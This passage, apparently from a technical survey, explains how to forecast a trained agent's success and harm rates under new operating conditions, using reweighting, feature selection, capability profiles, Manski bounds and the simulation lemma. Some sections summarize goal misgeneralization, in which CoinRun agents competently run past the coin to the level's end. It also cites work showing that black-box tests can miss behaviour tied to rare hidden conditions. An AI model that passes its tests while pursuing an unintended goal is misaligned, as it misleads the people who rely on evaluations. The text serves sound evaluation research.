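| Task failure | 4.18% | 4.81% |
| Harmful failure | 5.47% | 0.007% |

O'Brien and colleagues report a 700-fold reduction in harmful failures. The exact factor is uncertain because 0.007% of 100,000 runs is only seven collisions, which is compatible with a reduction of anywhere from about 400 to 2,000 times. The researchers were surprised that the success rate rose, because they had expected such a rule only to reduce harm. With the shorter goal, the arm stayed back until the obstacle was gone and then advanced, which turned many former collisions into successes.

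Reweighting the old results could not have produced these figures, because the old tests were run on the network alone and the Safety Function changes how the arm behaves in every scenario with a distant goal. The old tests did give reason to expect fewer collisions. The goal influences the arm's movements only through the network's input, so with the Safety Function an arm whose goal is at 45 inches should move much as it used to when the goal was near 38 inches, where no test had ended in a collision. But whether the arm gets to 45 inches depends on how far it overshoots the goal it was given, and the old results at 38 inches recorded only success or failure, so finding out took new tests. A forecaster can reweight the new results for other operating conditions, but any forecast of harm would then depend on the weights of just seven collisions.

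## Choosing the features that describe the operating conditions

Reweighting suited the robot arm because three numbers (obstacle speed, start time and goal) determined almost everything that affected an attempt. Outside a simulation, someone has to decide which properties of a scenario to record. These properties, such as brightness or the type of floor, are called *context features*, and one combination of their values is a *context*. A forecast based on too few features can miss whatever makes the agent fail, but using too many leaves most contexts without tests.

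### The stability premise

In their 2021 paper on a pedestrian detector, O'Brien and colleagues state the assumption on which reweighting depends. Contexts may become more or less common between testing and use, but the expected performance within each context stays the same. Let $s_\tau(c)$ be the success rate in context $c$ under the testing conditions and $s_O(c)$ the rate in the same context under the operating conditions. With $p_O(c)$ as the frequency of context $c$ in use, the forecast error has the same form as the error from cells:

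$$\hat{D}_O - D_O = \sum_c p_O(c)\,[\,s_\tau(c) - s_O(c)\,].$$

If the agent's success rate in each context changes by at most 3 percentage points between testing and use, the forecast will be off by at most 3 points, regardless of how often each context occurs. One accurate forecast does not prove that these rates stayed about the same, because changes in opposite directions can cancel out.

For the arm, the rates differed because the mix of speeds within a cell changed. They can also differ because of a property that nobody measured. Let $h$ be such a hidden variable, and suppose that success depends only on $c$ and $h$. Then

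$$\hat{D}_O - D_O = \sum_c p_O(c) \sum_h [\,p_\tau(h \mid c) - p_O(h \mid c)\,]\, s(c, h).$$

A hidden variable can spoil the forecast only if it affects success and its frequency within some context differs between testing and use.

### Worn tyres

Suppose engineers test delivery robots on dry and wet floors. They record whether the floor is wet but not whether the tyres are worn. One robot in ten has worn tyres during the tests, and six in ten have them after a year of use. The success rates below are invented.

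| | New tyres | Worn tyres | In testing (10% worn) | In use (60% worn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry floor | 98% | 96% | 97.8% | 96.8% |
| Wet floor | 90% | 50% | 86.0% | 66.0% |

The forecaster knows that half the floors in use are wet and has plenty of tests on both wet and dry floors, so nothing in the records looks wrong. The forecast is 91.9%, the average of 97.8% on dry floors and 86% on wet ones. The true rate is 81.4%, and wet floors account for 10 of the 10.5 points of error. More tests with the same tyres would make the forecast more precise but would not correct this error.

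The premise can fail even if one robot in ten has worn tyres in both periods, because the formula uses the frequency of $h$ *within* each context, not its overall frequency. If a dispatcher sends all the robots with worn tyres to the wet floors, they make up a fifth of the robots there, and the success rate on wet floors drops from 86% to 82%.

Recording the tyres would solve the problem, but it leaves fewer tests per context. If 200 of 1,000 tests took place on wet floors, only about 20 of those 200 involved worn tyres. That combination makes up 30% of the operating conditions, so those 20 tests would get 30% of the weight in the forecast.

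Forecasters can use existing test results to look for variables that weren't recorded. If robots at two test sites succeed at clearly different rates under the same recorded conditions, an unrecorded variable is affecting performance. Similar success rates are weaker evidence that no such variable exists, because it may have the same value at both sites. For example, tyre wear could affect performance, but the tests wouldn't show it if the robots at both sites had new tyres.

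### Why nobody can record everything

Contexts multiply in the same way as the cells for the robot arm: $J$ features with $m$ values each make $m^J$ of them.

O'Brien and colleagues had nine candidate features for each pedestrian: time of day, weather, scene type, image brightness, brightness of the box around the pedestrian, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and three counts of the pedestrians in the image (in the road, off it and in total). With numerical features divided into ten bins, there are up to 10.8 million contexts, although some combinations are impossible. The test set contained 11,653 pedestrians, so even if each had a different context, only about one context in a thousand would have a test.

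### Selecting features step by step

The 2021 paper's solution is a *Context Subspace*, a small set of features chosen for the information they give about performance. O'Brien and colleagues tested Faster R-CNN, a supervised network that draws boxes around objects in a picture, on 10,000 images from Berkeley Deep Drive, a collection of road scenes from across the United States. The network takes no actions, so it is not an agent. The loss was 0 for each pedestrian it detected and 1 for each it missed. Performance is *recall*, the share of pedestrians that the network detects, so false alarms do not count.

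The method first calculates the mutual information between the loss $L$ and each feature $C$:

$$I(L, C) = \sum_{\ell} \sum_{c} p(\ell, c) \log \frac{p(\ell, c)}{p(\ell)\,p(c)}.$$

Mutual information measures how much a feature reduces uncertainty about whether the network missed a pedestrian. For example, suppose half the pedestrians are in dark images, and the network misses 60% of those and 20% of the rest. Knowing whether the image is dark then provides about 0.12 bits, compared with 0.97 bits for knowing the outcome. The feature with the highest mutual information enters the subspace first.

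A second feature may largely repeat the first. From the second round on, the method therefore scores each candidate $F$ by subtracting its overlap with every feature $G$ in the set $\mathcal{S}$ of those already chosen:

$$\Delta I(F) = I(L, F) - \sum_{G \in \mathcal{S}} I(F, G).$$

The feature with the highest score joins the subspace, and the procedure repeats. The subtraction penalizes overlap heavily. Suppose that time of day ("night" or "day") matches brightness ("dark" or "light") for 90% of pedestrians. The overlap is then 0.53 bits, so even if time of day predicted misses as well as brightness does, its score would be about −0.41. A feature that provides only 0.01 bits but is unrelated to brightness would score higher.

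O'Brien and colleagues present this score as an easily computed approximation to *interaction information*, which they define for two features as $I(L, C^2) - I(L, C^2 \mid C^1)$. But that quantity is greatest when the second feature duplicates the first, and a selector should avoid duplicates. The useful quantity is $I(L, C^2 \mid C^1)$, the information that the second feature adds once the first is known. The score is better understood as a rule of thumb for finding informative features that don't overlap.

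Mutual information can undervalue a feature for two reasons. Features that matter only in combination can score low on their own. If light clothing hides people against snow and dark clothing hides them at night, clothing colour alone may not help predict misses. Mutual information is also an average over all pedestrians, so a rare condition contributes little to the score even if the network always fails in it. Someone forecasting harm may have to keep a feature that marks such a condition, regardless of its score.

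The last step is to decide how many features to keep. O'Brien and colleagues split the test pedestrians at random into two halves, calculated the miss rate in each context from one half, and reweighted these rates to forecast the miss rate in the other half. They repeated this 50 times for each number of features from one to six. The average error was lowest with three features, at 0.63 percentage points.

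This procedure can show that a subspace has too many empty contexts. It is a poor test of whether the features help under a distribution shift, because two random halves of the same data do not differ systematically. If the network misses 30 to 50% of pedestrians and the misses are independent, using the overall miss rate of one half to predict that of the other would give an average error of about 0.7 percentage points, even without any features. Choosing features on daytime images and checking them on night images would be a harder test.

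### Forecasts for familiar and unfamiliar datasets

The three chosen features were image brightness, whether the pedestrian was in the road, and the type of scene (city street, residential or highway). Dividing brightness into ten bins gives 10 × 2 × 3 = 60 contexts. Time of day ranked only fifth, perhaps because brightness already carries most of the same information.

O'Brien and colleagues then used the other 70,000 Berkeley images to define four operating conditions: small or large groups of pedestrians, by day or night. Observed recall ranged from 47% to 87%. For pedestrians off the road, the forecasts were wrong by about 0.5 to 2.5 percentage points. For those in the road, the forecasts were all too low, by 2 to 5 points except for a larger error for large groups at night, a category with a single image. The test set had only 484 pedestrians in the road to cover 30 contexts, and the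 method counts untested contexts as certain failures.

These results offer some support for the stability premise, because the operating conditions differed in time of day and group size, which were not among the three features. If either had had a large effect within the 60 contexts, the forecasts should have been worse. But all the images came from the same collection, and the frequencies of the contexts were calculated from annotated pedestrians. In a new city, the forecaster would have to estimate how many pedestrians stand in dark parts of residential streets without annotations.

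Two other datasets were a harder test. JAAD contains mainly daytime scenes from North America and Europe, and Cityscapes contains daytime scenes from German cities in fair weather. The errors were around 10 points, and the smallest was 5 points, for pedestrians in the road in JAAD. The forecasts underestimated recall on JAAD and overestimated it on Cityscapes, so a developer relying on the Cityscapes forecast would have expected the car to miss fewer pedestrians than it did.

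O'Brien and colleagues expected a consistent offset because the datasets differ in their cameras and how these were mounted, which none of the 60 contexts records. They consider the results promising, but a forecaster cannot use an offset that is positive on one dataset and negative on another to correct predictions for a third.

### Using the network's own features

The group's next method, in *Mapping DNN Embedding Manifolds for Network Generalization Prediction* (O'Brien, Bukowski and colleagues, 2022), replaces hand-chosen features with each image's *embedding*, the list of numbers that the network computes just before its final layer. The group studied supervised classifiers that recognise pedestrians, skin cancer or animals. A decision tree divides the embeddings of the test images into regions according to whether the classifier was right or wrong. The method then uses unlabelled images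 from the new conditions to estimate how often each region will occur, and the forecast is the usual weighted average. An image counts as "unknown" if its embedding lies outside the range of the test embeddings in its region.

Embeddings can reflect a change of camera that no one recorded. The stability premise must still hold, but for regions of the embedding instead of named contexts. It can fail because a blurred image may fall in the same region as a sharp one but be harder to classify.

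O'Brien and colleagues report that their method gave the best forecasts in 13 of 15 cases. In six of the 15, the older method could not make a forecast because the datasets had no labelled features. Of the other nine, the new method did better in seven if unknown images counted as correct, but in only three if they counted as failures. On JAAD, for example, one classifier failed on 12% of images. The new method forecast 10% failures and a further 11% unknown, so the true rate lay between 10% and 21%, the forecasts under the two ways of counting.

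### What changes for an agent

An agent's actions help determine what it encounters next, whereas a detector's output for one picture has no effect on the next picture. In the arm experiment, how often the arm is in each position when the obstacle reaches it depends on the policy. That position would predict collisions extremely well, but nobody could look up how often each position occurs in new conditions, or measure it without running the agent there.

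The features must therefore be fixed before the agent acts, or at least be beyond its influence. The obstacle's start time meets this requirement, even though the obstacle may start after the arm does. Most of a policy network's embeddings do not, because after the first observation they come from states that the agent's actions helped produce.

A forecaster also can't simply copy a list of features from another system. Brightness ranked first for the pedestrian detector, but it seems to matter much less to robot arms. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) compared four policies, all trained by imitation, in normal and dim light. Each policy made ten attempts at each light level, and none gained or lost more than one success. With so few attempts, however, the intervals for single policies reached about 40 percentage points either way. As the title suggests,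 a camera can compensate for a dark room before the policy receives the image, so room light and image brightness are different features. In the simulated tests of *RoboLab* (2026), generalist robot policies succeeded in 90 to 100% of attempts when the lighting changed, even when its intensity changed 500-fold, but they depended heavily on the wrist camera staying close to its usual position.

### Learning success as a function of the scenario

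A forecaster can fit a function that predicts performance from the features, instead of calculating a separate success rate for every context. Liao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, did this for a robot arm whose policy learned from human demonstrations. They varied object position, table height and camera position, and ran all 2,331 feasible combinations across three tasks to establish the true performance. Then they measured how well a model could estimate that performance from at most 100 trials per task.

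One of their models, a *Gaussian process*, predicts the result at an untested combination from the results at similar ones. It measures the similarity of scenarios $x$ and $x'$ by

$$k(x, x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left( - \sum_i \frac{(x_i - x'_i)^2}{\ell_i^2} \right).$$

The fitting procedure estimates the length $\ell_i$ for each feature. A short length means that performance changes quickly with that feature, so the lengths indicate which features matter. When the model's uncertainty guided the choice of the next trial, the model typically needed 20 to 40 fewer trials to match the best accuracy of random testing.

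Performance was most sensitive to object position, then to camera position, and least to table height. Liao and colleagues point out that such rankings depend on how far each feature is moved. Their camera moved about 2.5 feet, while the table moved 1 inch. The model also accurately predicted performance for camera positions and table heights that were included in the tests but absent from the policy's training demonstrations. This shows that the model can interpolate between tested conditions, but not that it can extrapolate beyond them. The lighting never changed, so the model could not learn its effect.

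Liao and colleagues also found that the effects of the features roughly added up. An unfamiliar camera position combined with an unfamiliar table height lowered performance by about the sum of the losses from each change alone. If this held generally, three features with ten values each would need 28 estimates instead of one for each of the 1,000 contexts. It does not always hold. In the delivery robot example, worn tyres lower the success rate by 2 points on a dry floor, and a wet floor lowers it by 8 points with new tyres. Adding these losses gives a forecast of 88% for worn tyres on a wet floor, but the true rate is 50%.

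### Capability profiles

A more structured approach estimates what an agent can do and compares this with what each scenario requires. *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation* (Burden, Voudouris and colleagues, 2023) applied this approach to 68 entrants in the Animal-AI Olympics. Agents in this contest, usually trained by reinforcement learning, had to find and reach a reward in a three-dimensional arena. The features, all fixed before the agent moves, were the size of the reward, its distance, whether it lay to the left or right, and whether it started behind the agent.

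The model gives each agent a navigation ability $a_n$ and a visual ability $a_v$. Leaving out a term for random noise, the probability of success is

$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma(a_n - d_n)\;\sigma(a_v - d_v), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}},$$

where the navigation demand $d_n$ rises with distance and also depends on direction, including any preference the agent has for turning left or right. The visual demand $d_v$ rises as the reward gets smaller. The two terms multiply because good navigation is useless to an agent that cannot see the reward. Bayesian inference starts with a broad range of possible abilities and narrows it to those that fit the agent's results. The fitted abilities then give a probability of success for any new combination of features.

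Forecasting from profiles needs far fewer tests than a table of contexts does, and Burden and colleagues had only 69 tasks. They repeatedly held out a fifth of the tasks and scored the forecasts by the average squared difference between the predicted probability of success and the outcome (1 for success, 0 for failure). For agents that succeeded in 20 to 70% of tasks, the profiles predicted better than the agent's average success rate did. The held-out tasks were chosen at random, so the experiment did not test how well the profiles predict when conditions change.

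Such a profile is economical because it assumes how each feature affects success. O'Brien and colleagues' robot arm failed its task only when obstacles were very slow, but someone building such a profile for it might well have assumed that faster obstacles make the task harder.

A second experiment by Burden and colleagues shows the effect of a missing feature. One team invented 30 artificial agents with known abilities, and another tried to recover these abilities from simulated results on tests of object permanence, the understanding that hidden objects still exist. On a scale from 0 to 1, the typical error for this ability was 0.13 for the 13 agents built only from features in the model, but 0.28 for all 30. Agent 23 had object permanence in tasks with cups and passed only 10% of other tasks. Because the model had no feature for the type of task, it wrongly indicated that the agent lacked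 the ability. A forecast based on that profile would have been too pessimistic for cup tasks.

Tešić, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the high score*, built profiles for entries in the Melting Pot contest, where agents had to cooperate or compete with unfamiliar partners. Some entries used learned policies and at least one used hand-written rules. Each scenario was labelled with social demands such as reciprocity or following conventions, and the model used seven of them. It predicts an entry's score by multiplying seven terms, one for each demand. The term is the entry's ability for that demand if the demand is present, and a base rate if it is absent. An entry with a base rate of 0.95 and an ability of 0.6 for reciprocity has an expected score of 0.70 in a scenario with none of the seven demands and 0.44 in one with only reciprocity.

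For most entries, the profiles predicted performance better than a forecast of the average score did, but for several entries neither the profiles nor standard machine-learning predictors did well. Tešić and colleagues suggest that the labels missed something important. This may be the physical environment, since the model left it out and the winning entry used rules tailored to particular environments.

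Three of the labels, time pressure, ostracism and choice of partner, also always occurred together in the 51 scenarios. We therefore cannot tell from the results which of them made a scenario hard, and a forecast for a scenario with only one of them would be a guess. The experiment did not strictly test forecasts on new scenarios either. Tešić and colleagues averaged each entry's results in groups of five attempts, then randomly assigned 80% of these averages to fitting and 20% to checking. Since most entries had 16 averages per scenario, practically every scenario appeared in both sets.

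Researchers have since built ability profiles for language models, as Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study’s model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks* (2026) reports. They have also built profiles for agents based on language models, but *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) found that for some agents, every predictive model tested did worse than predicting the average score.

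## What test results cannot settle about untested conditions

Every forecast so far has relied on tests that cover the operating conditions, if only sparsely. Suppose instead that the arm is tested only against obstacles moving at up to 10 inches per second, but one in five operating scenarios has a faster obstacle. A short argument shows that no method can determine from the tests alone how the arm would perform against those faster obstacles.

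### Two factories with the same test results

Suppose there are two factories in which obstacles slower than 10 inches per second behave exactly as they did in the tests. In factory A, faster obstacles also travel in a straight line, and the arm always succeeds against them. In factory B, the faster obstacles are carts that swerve towards the arm, and it always fails. A forecaster who has only the policy, the test results and the frequency of each speed has the same information about both factories and must make the same forecast, even though the true success rates differ by 20 percentage points.

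Let $u$ be the probability that an operating scenario lies outside the support of the tests, $f$ the forecast, and $D_A$ and $D_B$ the true success rates. Then

$$|f - D_A| + |f - D_B| \ge |D_A - D_B| = u,$$

so the forecast is wrong by at least $u/2$ in one of the factories, here 10 points. A million more tests at the old speeds would leave this figure unchanged.

The argument needs three premises: the forecaster has no results from the new conditions, the tests don't cover every operating scenario, and both factories are possible as far as the forecaster knows. Access to the network's parameters doesn't help, because the forecaster can use them to calculate which action the network will choose for any observation, but not what the factory will do next.

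A similar problem arises when a condition is rare in testing rather than absent. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (2026) considers AI models whose behaviour depends on a hidden condition that is rare in tests but common in use. It proves that an evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs cannot reliably estimate the risk in use if the condition is expected to occur only a few times during testing. For example, if each test has a 1 in 1,000 chance of including the condition, 1,000 tests have a 37% chance of missing it completely.

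A model that has trained on the test cases may also have memorised them. *Toward a Theory of Evaluability* (Talwar, 2026) shows that an evaluator who sees just the model's outputs on those cases can judge it accurately only if a small set of cases makes up nearly all of the distribution. If the evaluator can query the model on a few additional inputs, evaluation becomes possible in some other situations.

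### Agents that pass their tests and fail nearby

The two factories are invented, but trained agents do fail just outside their tests. In *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Witty, Lee and colleagues (2018) studied Amidar, an Atari game in which the player fills in the lines of a grid while avoiding five enemies. They trained an agent with a refined version of DQN, always from the same starting position. They also built an editable copy of the game, which let them start the agent in states that no sequence of actions could have produced, such as a new game with one line segment already filled.

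In one example, filling a single segment cut the agent's reward by about a factor of ten, even though it left the agent less to do. When Witty and colleagues filled up to four segments or moved the starting position, the agent mostly stood still, and often the game ended before it had completed a segment. Agents trained on boards with filled segments earned 77% of the original agent's normal reward, and those trained with random starting positions earned 90%, so the new boards were not much harder to play.

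A forecaster could use the agent's own estimates of future reward. In ordinary games the errors in these estimates were small and roughly balanced around zero, but in the edited games the estimates were always too high. Ordinary tests would therefore have given the forecaster good reason to trust estimates that failed when the conditions changed.

The agent in Amidar lost its competence, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues later found agents that stayed competent while pursuing the wrong goal (*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2021). In CoinRun, a platform game, the agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only for reaching a coin. The researchers trained agents with PPO on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. On those levels, going to the coin and simply going right earn the same return, so a tester could run a million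 of them without learning which policy the agent had acquired. When they put the coin in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end.

A third policy, going to the end wall, also fits the training levels. To rule it out, the researchers made the wall permeable, and the agent kept going through it in all 114 cases where it got that far. PPO also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward. Its estimates were highest next to the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. As in Amidar, the training procedure's own reward estimates would have been a bad forecast.

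In another experiment, agents learned to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze and then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. They chose the gem in 89% of 102 cases. Nothing in the training levels favoured colour over shape, so the choice came from the tendencies of the network and the learning method.

More varied training helps, but it is hard to know in advance how much variety is needed. Witty and colleagues nearly doubled their agent's reward in the edited games by starting each training game with 50 random actions. In CoinRun, putting the coin in a random place in just 2% of training levels made agents miss it much less often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for agents to find them anywhere. But Langosco and colleagues' maze agents, trained to find cheese in or near one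 corner, kept using the cheese's location as a guide until the area where it could appear in training was quite large.

These remedies produce a different policy, but a forecaster has to predict how the existing one will behave. That requires varied tests. A few levels with the coin in the middle would have distinguished the two CoinRun policies.

### The interval that needs no assumption about untested scenarios

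A forecaster without such tests can still give a range. Let $s_T$ be the success rate in the tested part of the operating conditions and $s_U$ the rate in the untested part. The overall rate is

$$D_O = (1 - u)\, s_T + u\, s_U.$$

Nothing is known about $s_U$ except that it lies between 0 and 1. Putting in these two values gives

$$(1 - u)\, s_T \;\le\; D_O \;\le\; (1 - u)\, s_T + u.$$

If the tested scenarios make up 80% of operation and the agent succeeds in 90% of them, they contribute 0.8 × 90% = 72 percentage points to its overall success rate. The untested 20% can add anything from 0 to 20 points, so the overall rate lies between 72% and 92%. An estimate at the midpoint, 82%, is off by at most 10 points, and by the two-factory argument, no estimate can guarantee a smaller error.

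Statisticians call such ranges Manski bounds, after the economist Charles Manski. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) uses them to estimate the value of a policy that takes actions missing from the old data. The range always has width $u$, apart from sampling error. If the 90% comes from 400 tests, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 87% to 93%, and the range for overall success widens to about 70% to 94%. More tests of the same kind narrow the range towards 72% to 92%, but no further. The calculation also assumes that the 90% will hold in use, which is the stability premise applied to the tested conditions.

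The lower end, 72%, comes from counting every untested scenario as a failure, as O'Brien and colleagues did with the empty contexts of their pedestrian detector.

The interval is much less useful for rare harm. If tests cover 80% of scenarios and 1% of the tested scenarios end in harmful failure, the overall rate lies between 0.8% and 20.8%, and almost all of the upper limit comes from the untested 20%. A forecast of return also needs known limits on the return, because one untested scenario with an unlimited penalty would leave the forecast with no lower limit.

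### Four ways to narrow the interval

Narrowing the range requires ruling out some of the environments that are consistent with the test results. The table lists four kinds of added information and the environments each one rules out.

| Added information | Environments it excludes | Example for the arm |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Success changes abruptly just outside the tests | Success at 11 inches per second is close to success at 10 |
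| Known dynamics | The environment responds differently from a given model | Fast obstacles also move in a straight line at constant speed |
| Causal structure | A property believed irrelevant affects success | The colour of the obstacle has no effect |
| Data from the target | Results there differ from those just observed | The arm has made 20 attempts against fast obstacles |

If the dynamics are known, the forecaster can calculate what happens when the policy meets a fast obstacle. A causal assumption lets the forecaster apply old results to new scenarios that differ only in something irrelevant. For example, the arm's network has no input for colour, so painting the obstacle red should change nothing. But if the red obstacles also come from a supplier whose motors stall, the forecast fails even though the claim about colour is still true. Observations from the target without outcomes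 rule out fewer environments than scored attempts do, and these observations are subject to separate impossibility results.

### Smoothness

Khan and colleagues make smoothness precise with a *Lipschitz* condition, which limits how fast the success rate can change. If $d(x, x')$ is the distance between two scenarios, then

$$|s(x) - s(x')| \le L\, d(x, x').$$

Each tested scenario $x'$ then limits the success rate of every untested scenario $x$:

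$$\max_{x'} \,[\,s(x') - L\,d(x, x')\,] \;\le\; s(x) \;\le\; \min_{x'} \,[\,s(x') + L\,d(x, x')\,].$$

Averaging these limits over the untested scenarios gives the range for $s_U$. Suppose an arm succeeds in 90% of attempts at every tested speed up to 10 inches per second, and the untested 20% of scenarios have speeds spread evenly between 10 and 15. If the success rate can change by at most 4 points per inch per second, it is at least 86% at 11 inches per second and 70% at 15. The lower limit averages 80% over the untested scenarios, so overall success is at least 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 80% = 88%. Other values of $L$ give the following ranges.

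| Largest change per inch per second | Success against fast obstacles | Overall success |
|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 80% to 97.5% | 88.0% to 91.5% |
| 10 points | 65% to 99% | 85.0% to 91.8% |
| 20 points | 40.5% to 99.5% | 80.1% to 91.9% |
| No limit | 0% to 100% | 72% to 92% |

The conclusion depends heavily on $L$, and the tests can show only that a value is too small. Khan and colleagues tried several values on a biological dataset with eight measurements per item, each scaled from 0 to 1. Their fitted success function stayed within the limit $L = 1$ in 78.5% of samples of 1,000 observations, but in none of the samples of 3,000. It stayed within $L = 2$ in every sample of up to 4,000, but in only about 11% of the samples of 10,000. It stayed within $L = 5$ throughout, but that limit excludes little because it allows success to go from 0 to 100% when one measurement changes by 0.2.

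An assumed limit on how quickly the failure rate changes may fit all the tests and still be wrong just beyond them. If O'Brien and colleagues had tested their arm only with obstacles moving at 1 to 10 inches per second, they would have seen no task failures. A limit of 4 percentage points per inch per second would then have implied a failure rate of at most 4% for slower obstacles. In their actual tests, about half of the attempts at speeds of 0.80 inches per second or less ended in task failure.

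Khan and colleagues also discuss assuming only the direction in which success changes with speed, instead of the rate. If faster obstacles never make success more likely, success above 10 inches per second is at most 90%, and the range for overall success becomes 72% to 90%. This assumption lowers the upper end of the range, but success could still collapse above 10 inches per second.

### Changed dynamics and the simulation lemma

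Engineers often know the dynamics approximately. The *simulation lemma* bounds how much a fixed policy's expected return can differ between two environments with similar dynamics, such as the test environment and the place of use, or a model and reality. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) credits the lemma to Kearns and Singh (2002).

Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the probability that the environment moves from state $s$ to state $s'$ under the policy, and let $\hat{P}(s' \mid s)$ be the same probability in the other environment. Their *total-variation difference* is the largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any set of next states. Suppose this difference is at most $e$ in every state. If $e = 0.01$, one can pair the two environments so that, from the same state, they move to the same next state at least 99% of the time.

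Let the rewards $r(s)$ be the same in both environments and lie between 0 and 1. The expected return $V(s)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted return from the next state:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, V(s').$$

The same equation holds for $\hat{V}$ with $\hat{P}$. Subtracting one from the other, and adding and subtracting $\gamma \sum \hat{P}\, V$, gives

$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P - \hat{P}\big) V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}\, \big(V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\big).$$

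The first sum is the cost of one wrong step. Returns range from 0 to $1/(1-\gamma)$, and moving a probability of $e$ from the best state to the worst costs at most $e/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum is at most $\Delta$, the largest difference in return from any state. Therefore

$$\Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{1 - \gamma} + \gamma \Delta, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \Delta \le \frac{\gamma e}{(1 - \gamma)^2}.$$

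For $\gamma = 0.99$ and $e = 0.01$, the bound is 0.99 × 0.01 / 0.0001 = 99. The highest possible return is 100, so the lemma rules out almost nothing. One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ appears because the environments can diverge at any of roughly 100 steps that matter, and the other because one divergence can eliminate all the reward that follows. If instead the dynamics stay the same and each reward changes by up to 0.01, the return changes by at most 1.

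### When the bound is too pessimistic

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, identify a flaw in this calculation. It charges for a new divergence at every step, even on attempts that have already diverged, and so can count more than 100% of the probability. They track the overlap instead. After $t$ steps, the two distributions of states still share at least $(1-e)^t$ of their probability, and the bound becomes

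$$\Delta \le \frac{1}{1 - \gamma} - \frac{1}{1 - \gamma(1 - e)}.$$

In the example, this bound is 49.7 instead of 99. It cannot be tightened without more information, because some environments reach it. For example, suppose a robot earns 1 point per step while it stands. On the old floor it never falls, and its return is 100. On the new floor it has a 1% chance of falling at each step and can never get up, so its expected return is 50.3, a drop of 49.7.

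If the robot gets up after one step without reward, the same 1% chance of falling lowers its total reward by only about 1 point. This loss is 50 times smaller, even though $e$ is the same in both cases. Someone who knows that falls are temporary can therefore make a much better forecast than one based on the lemma alone.

The lemma also assumes that the largest error applies in every state, even states the policy never visits. The survey describes a second version that uses the average error over the available data and adds a term for the difference between the policy being evaluated and the one that collected the data.

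Total variation also ignores how far apart two outcomes are. Suppose a worn motor always moves the arm exactly 4.9 inches instead of exactly 5. The next position is never the same as before, so $e = 1$. The original bound is 9,900 and the improved one is 99, although the arm might still succeed nearly every time. Lobel and Parr mention related work that avoids this problem by assuming the dynamics are smooth.

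If the final state shows whether the attempt succeeded, the overlap implies that the success rates in the two environments differ by at most $1 - (1-e)^H$ after $H$ steps.

| Difference per step, $e$ | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 9.6 points | 63.4 points | 100 points |
| 0.001 | 1.0 | 9.5 | 63.2 |
| 0.0001 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 9.5 |

The arm makes 100 moves per attempt, so a guarantee within 1 point would require dynamics that match to about one part in 10,000 at every step. The old test results do not provide $e$, so the forecaster must know it from engineering or measure it in the new environment.

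A new mix of starting scenarios is easier to handle because the scenario is drawn only once per attempt. If the total variation distance between the old and new distributions is 0.05, the agent's success rates under them differ by at most 5 percentage points. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) estimates this distance by sorting tasks from evaluation and from use into cells and comparing the frequencies. With 1,000 cells and 100,000 tasks from each source, the estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 11 percentage points. Like reweighting, this method misses differences within a cell.

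### Guarantees that need answers from the new conditions

Data from the untested conditions can replace assumptions about them. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent went for the coin after it continued learning, without reward information, on levels where the coin was in a different place. This extra training changes the policy rather than forecasting how the original would perform.

For a fixed policy, recent work on language models offers a formal guarantee. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards trains a model on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code with unit tests. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, derive a lower limit on such a model's accuracy on new problems. The limit uses the number of training problems $m$, the number of answers per problem $n$, and the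 number of bits $C$ needed to describe how training changed the model. With probability at least $1 - \delta$,

$$\text{true accuracy} \;\ge\; \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n}}\right) \sqrt{\frac{C \ln 2 + 2 \ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}}.$$

A short description cannot store the answers to hundreds of thousands of problems, so high accuracy must come from a method that also works on new problems. To keep the description short, Zhu and colleagues first used reinforcement learning to train a model with 4 billion parameters as a teacher. They then trained a copy of the original model to imitate the teacher, adjusting only 3,984 numbers, and rounded each number to one of five values.

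For mathematics, the description took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 training problems. With 64 answers per problem, the formula subtracts about 8.6 points at 95% confidence. Measuring accuracy on a sample of 4,096 problems subtracts another 2.2 points. Across four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. These guarantees are useful for a learned model, but they apply only to new problems from the training distribution.

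Zhu and colleagues extend the result to a different distribution by assuming that a program can also score answers to problems drawn from it. The model answers $m'$ of the new problems, $n'$ times each, and the guarantee is the measured accuracy there minus

$$\left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\right) \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2m'}}.$$

With 4,096 problems and 64 answers to each, this margin is 2.4 points. The formula no longer includes any results from the old distribution. It also has no term for description length, because nobody used the new problems to choose the model. It is an ordinary margin of error for a test in the new conditions, so it can be used to certify performance only after sampling there, not to predict it beforehand. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds fail under a shift unless there is labelled data from the new domain, and they do not address environments whose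 dynamics change after training.

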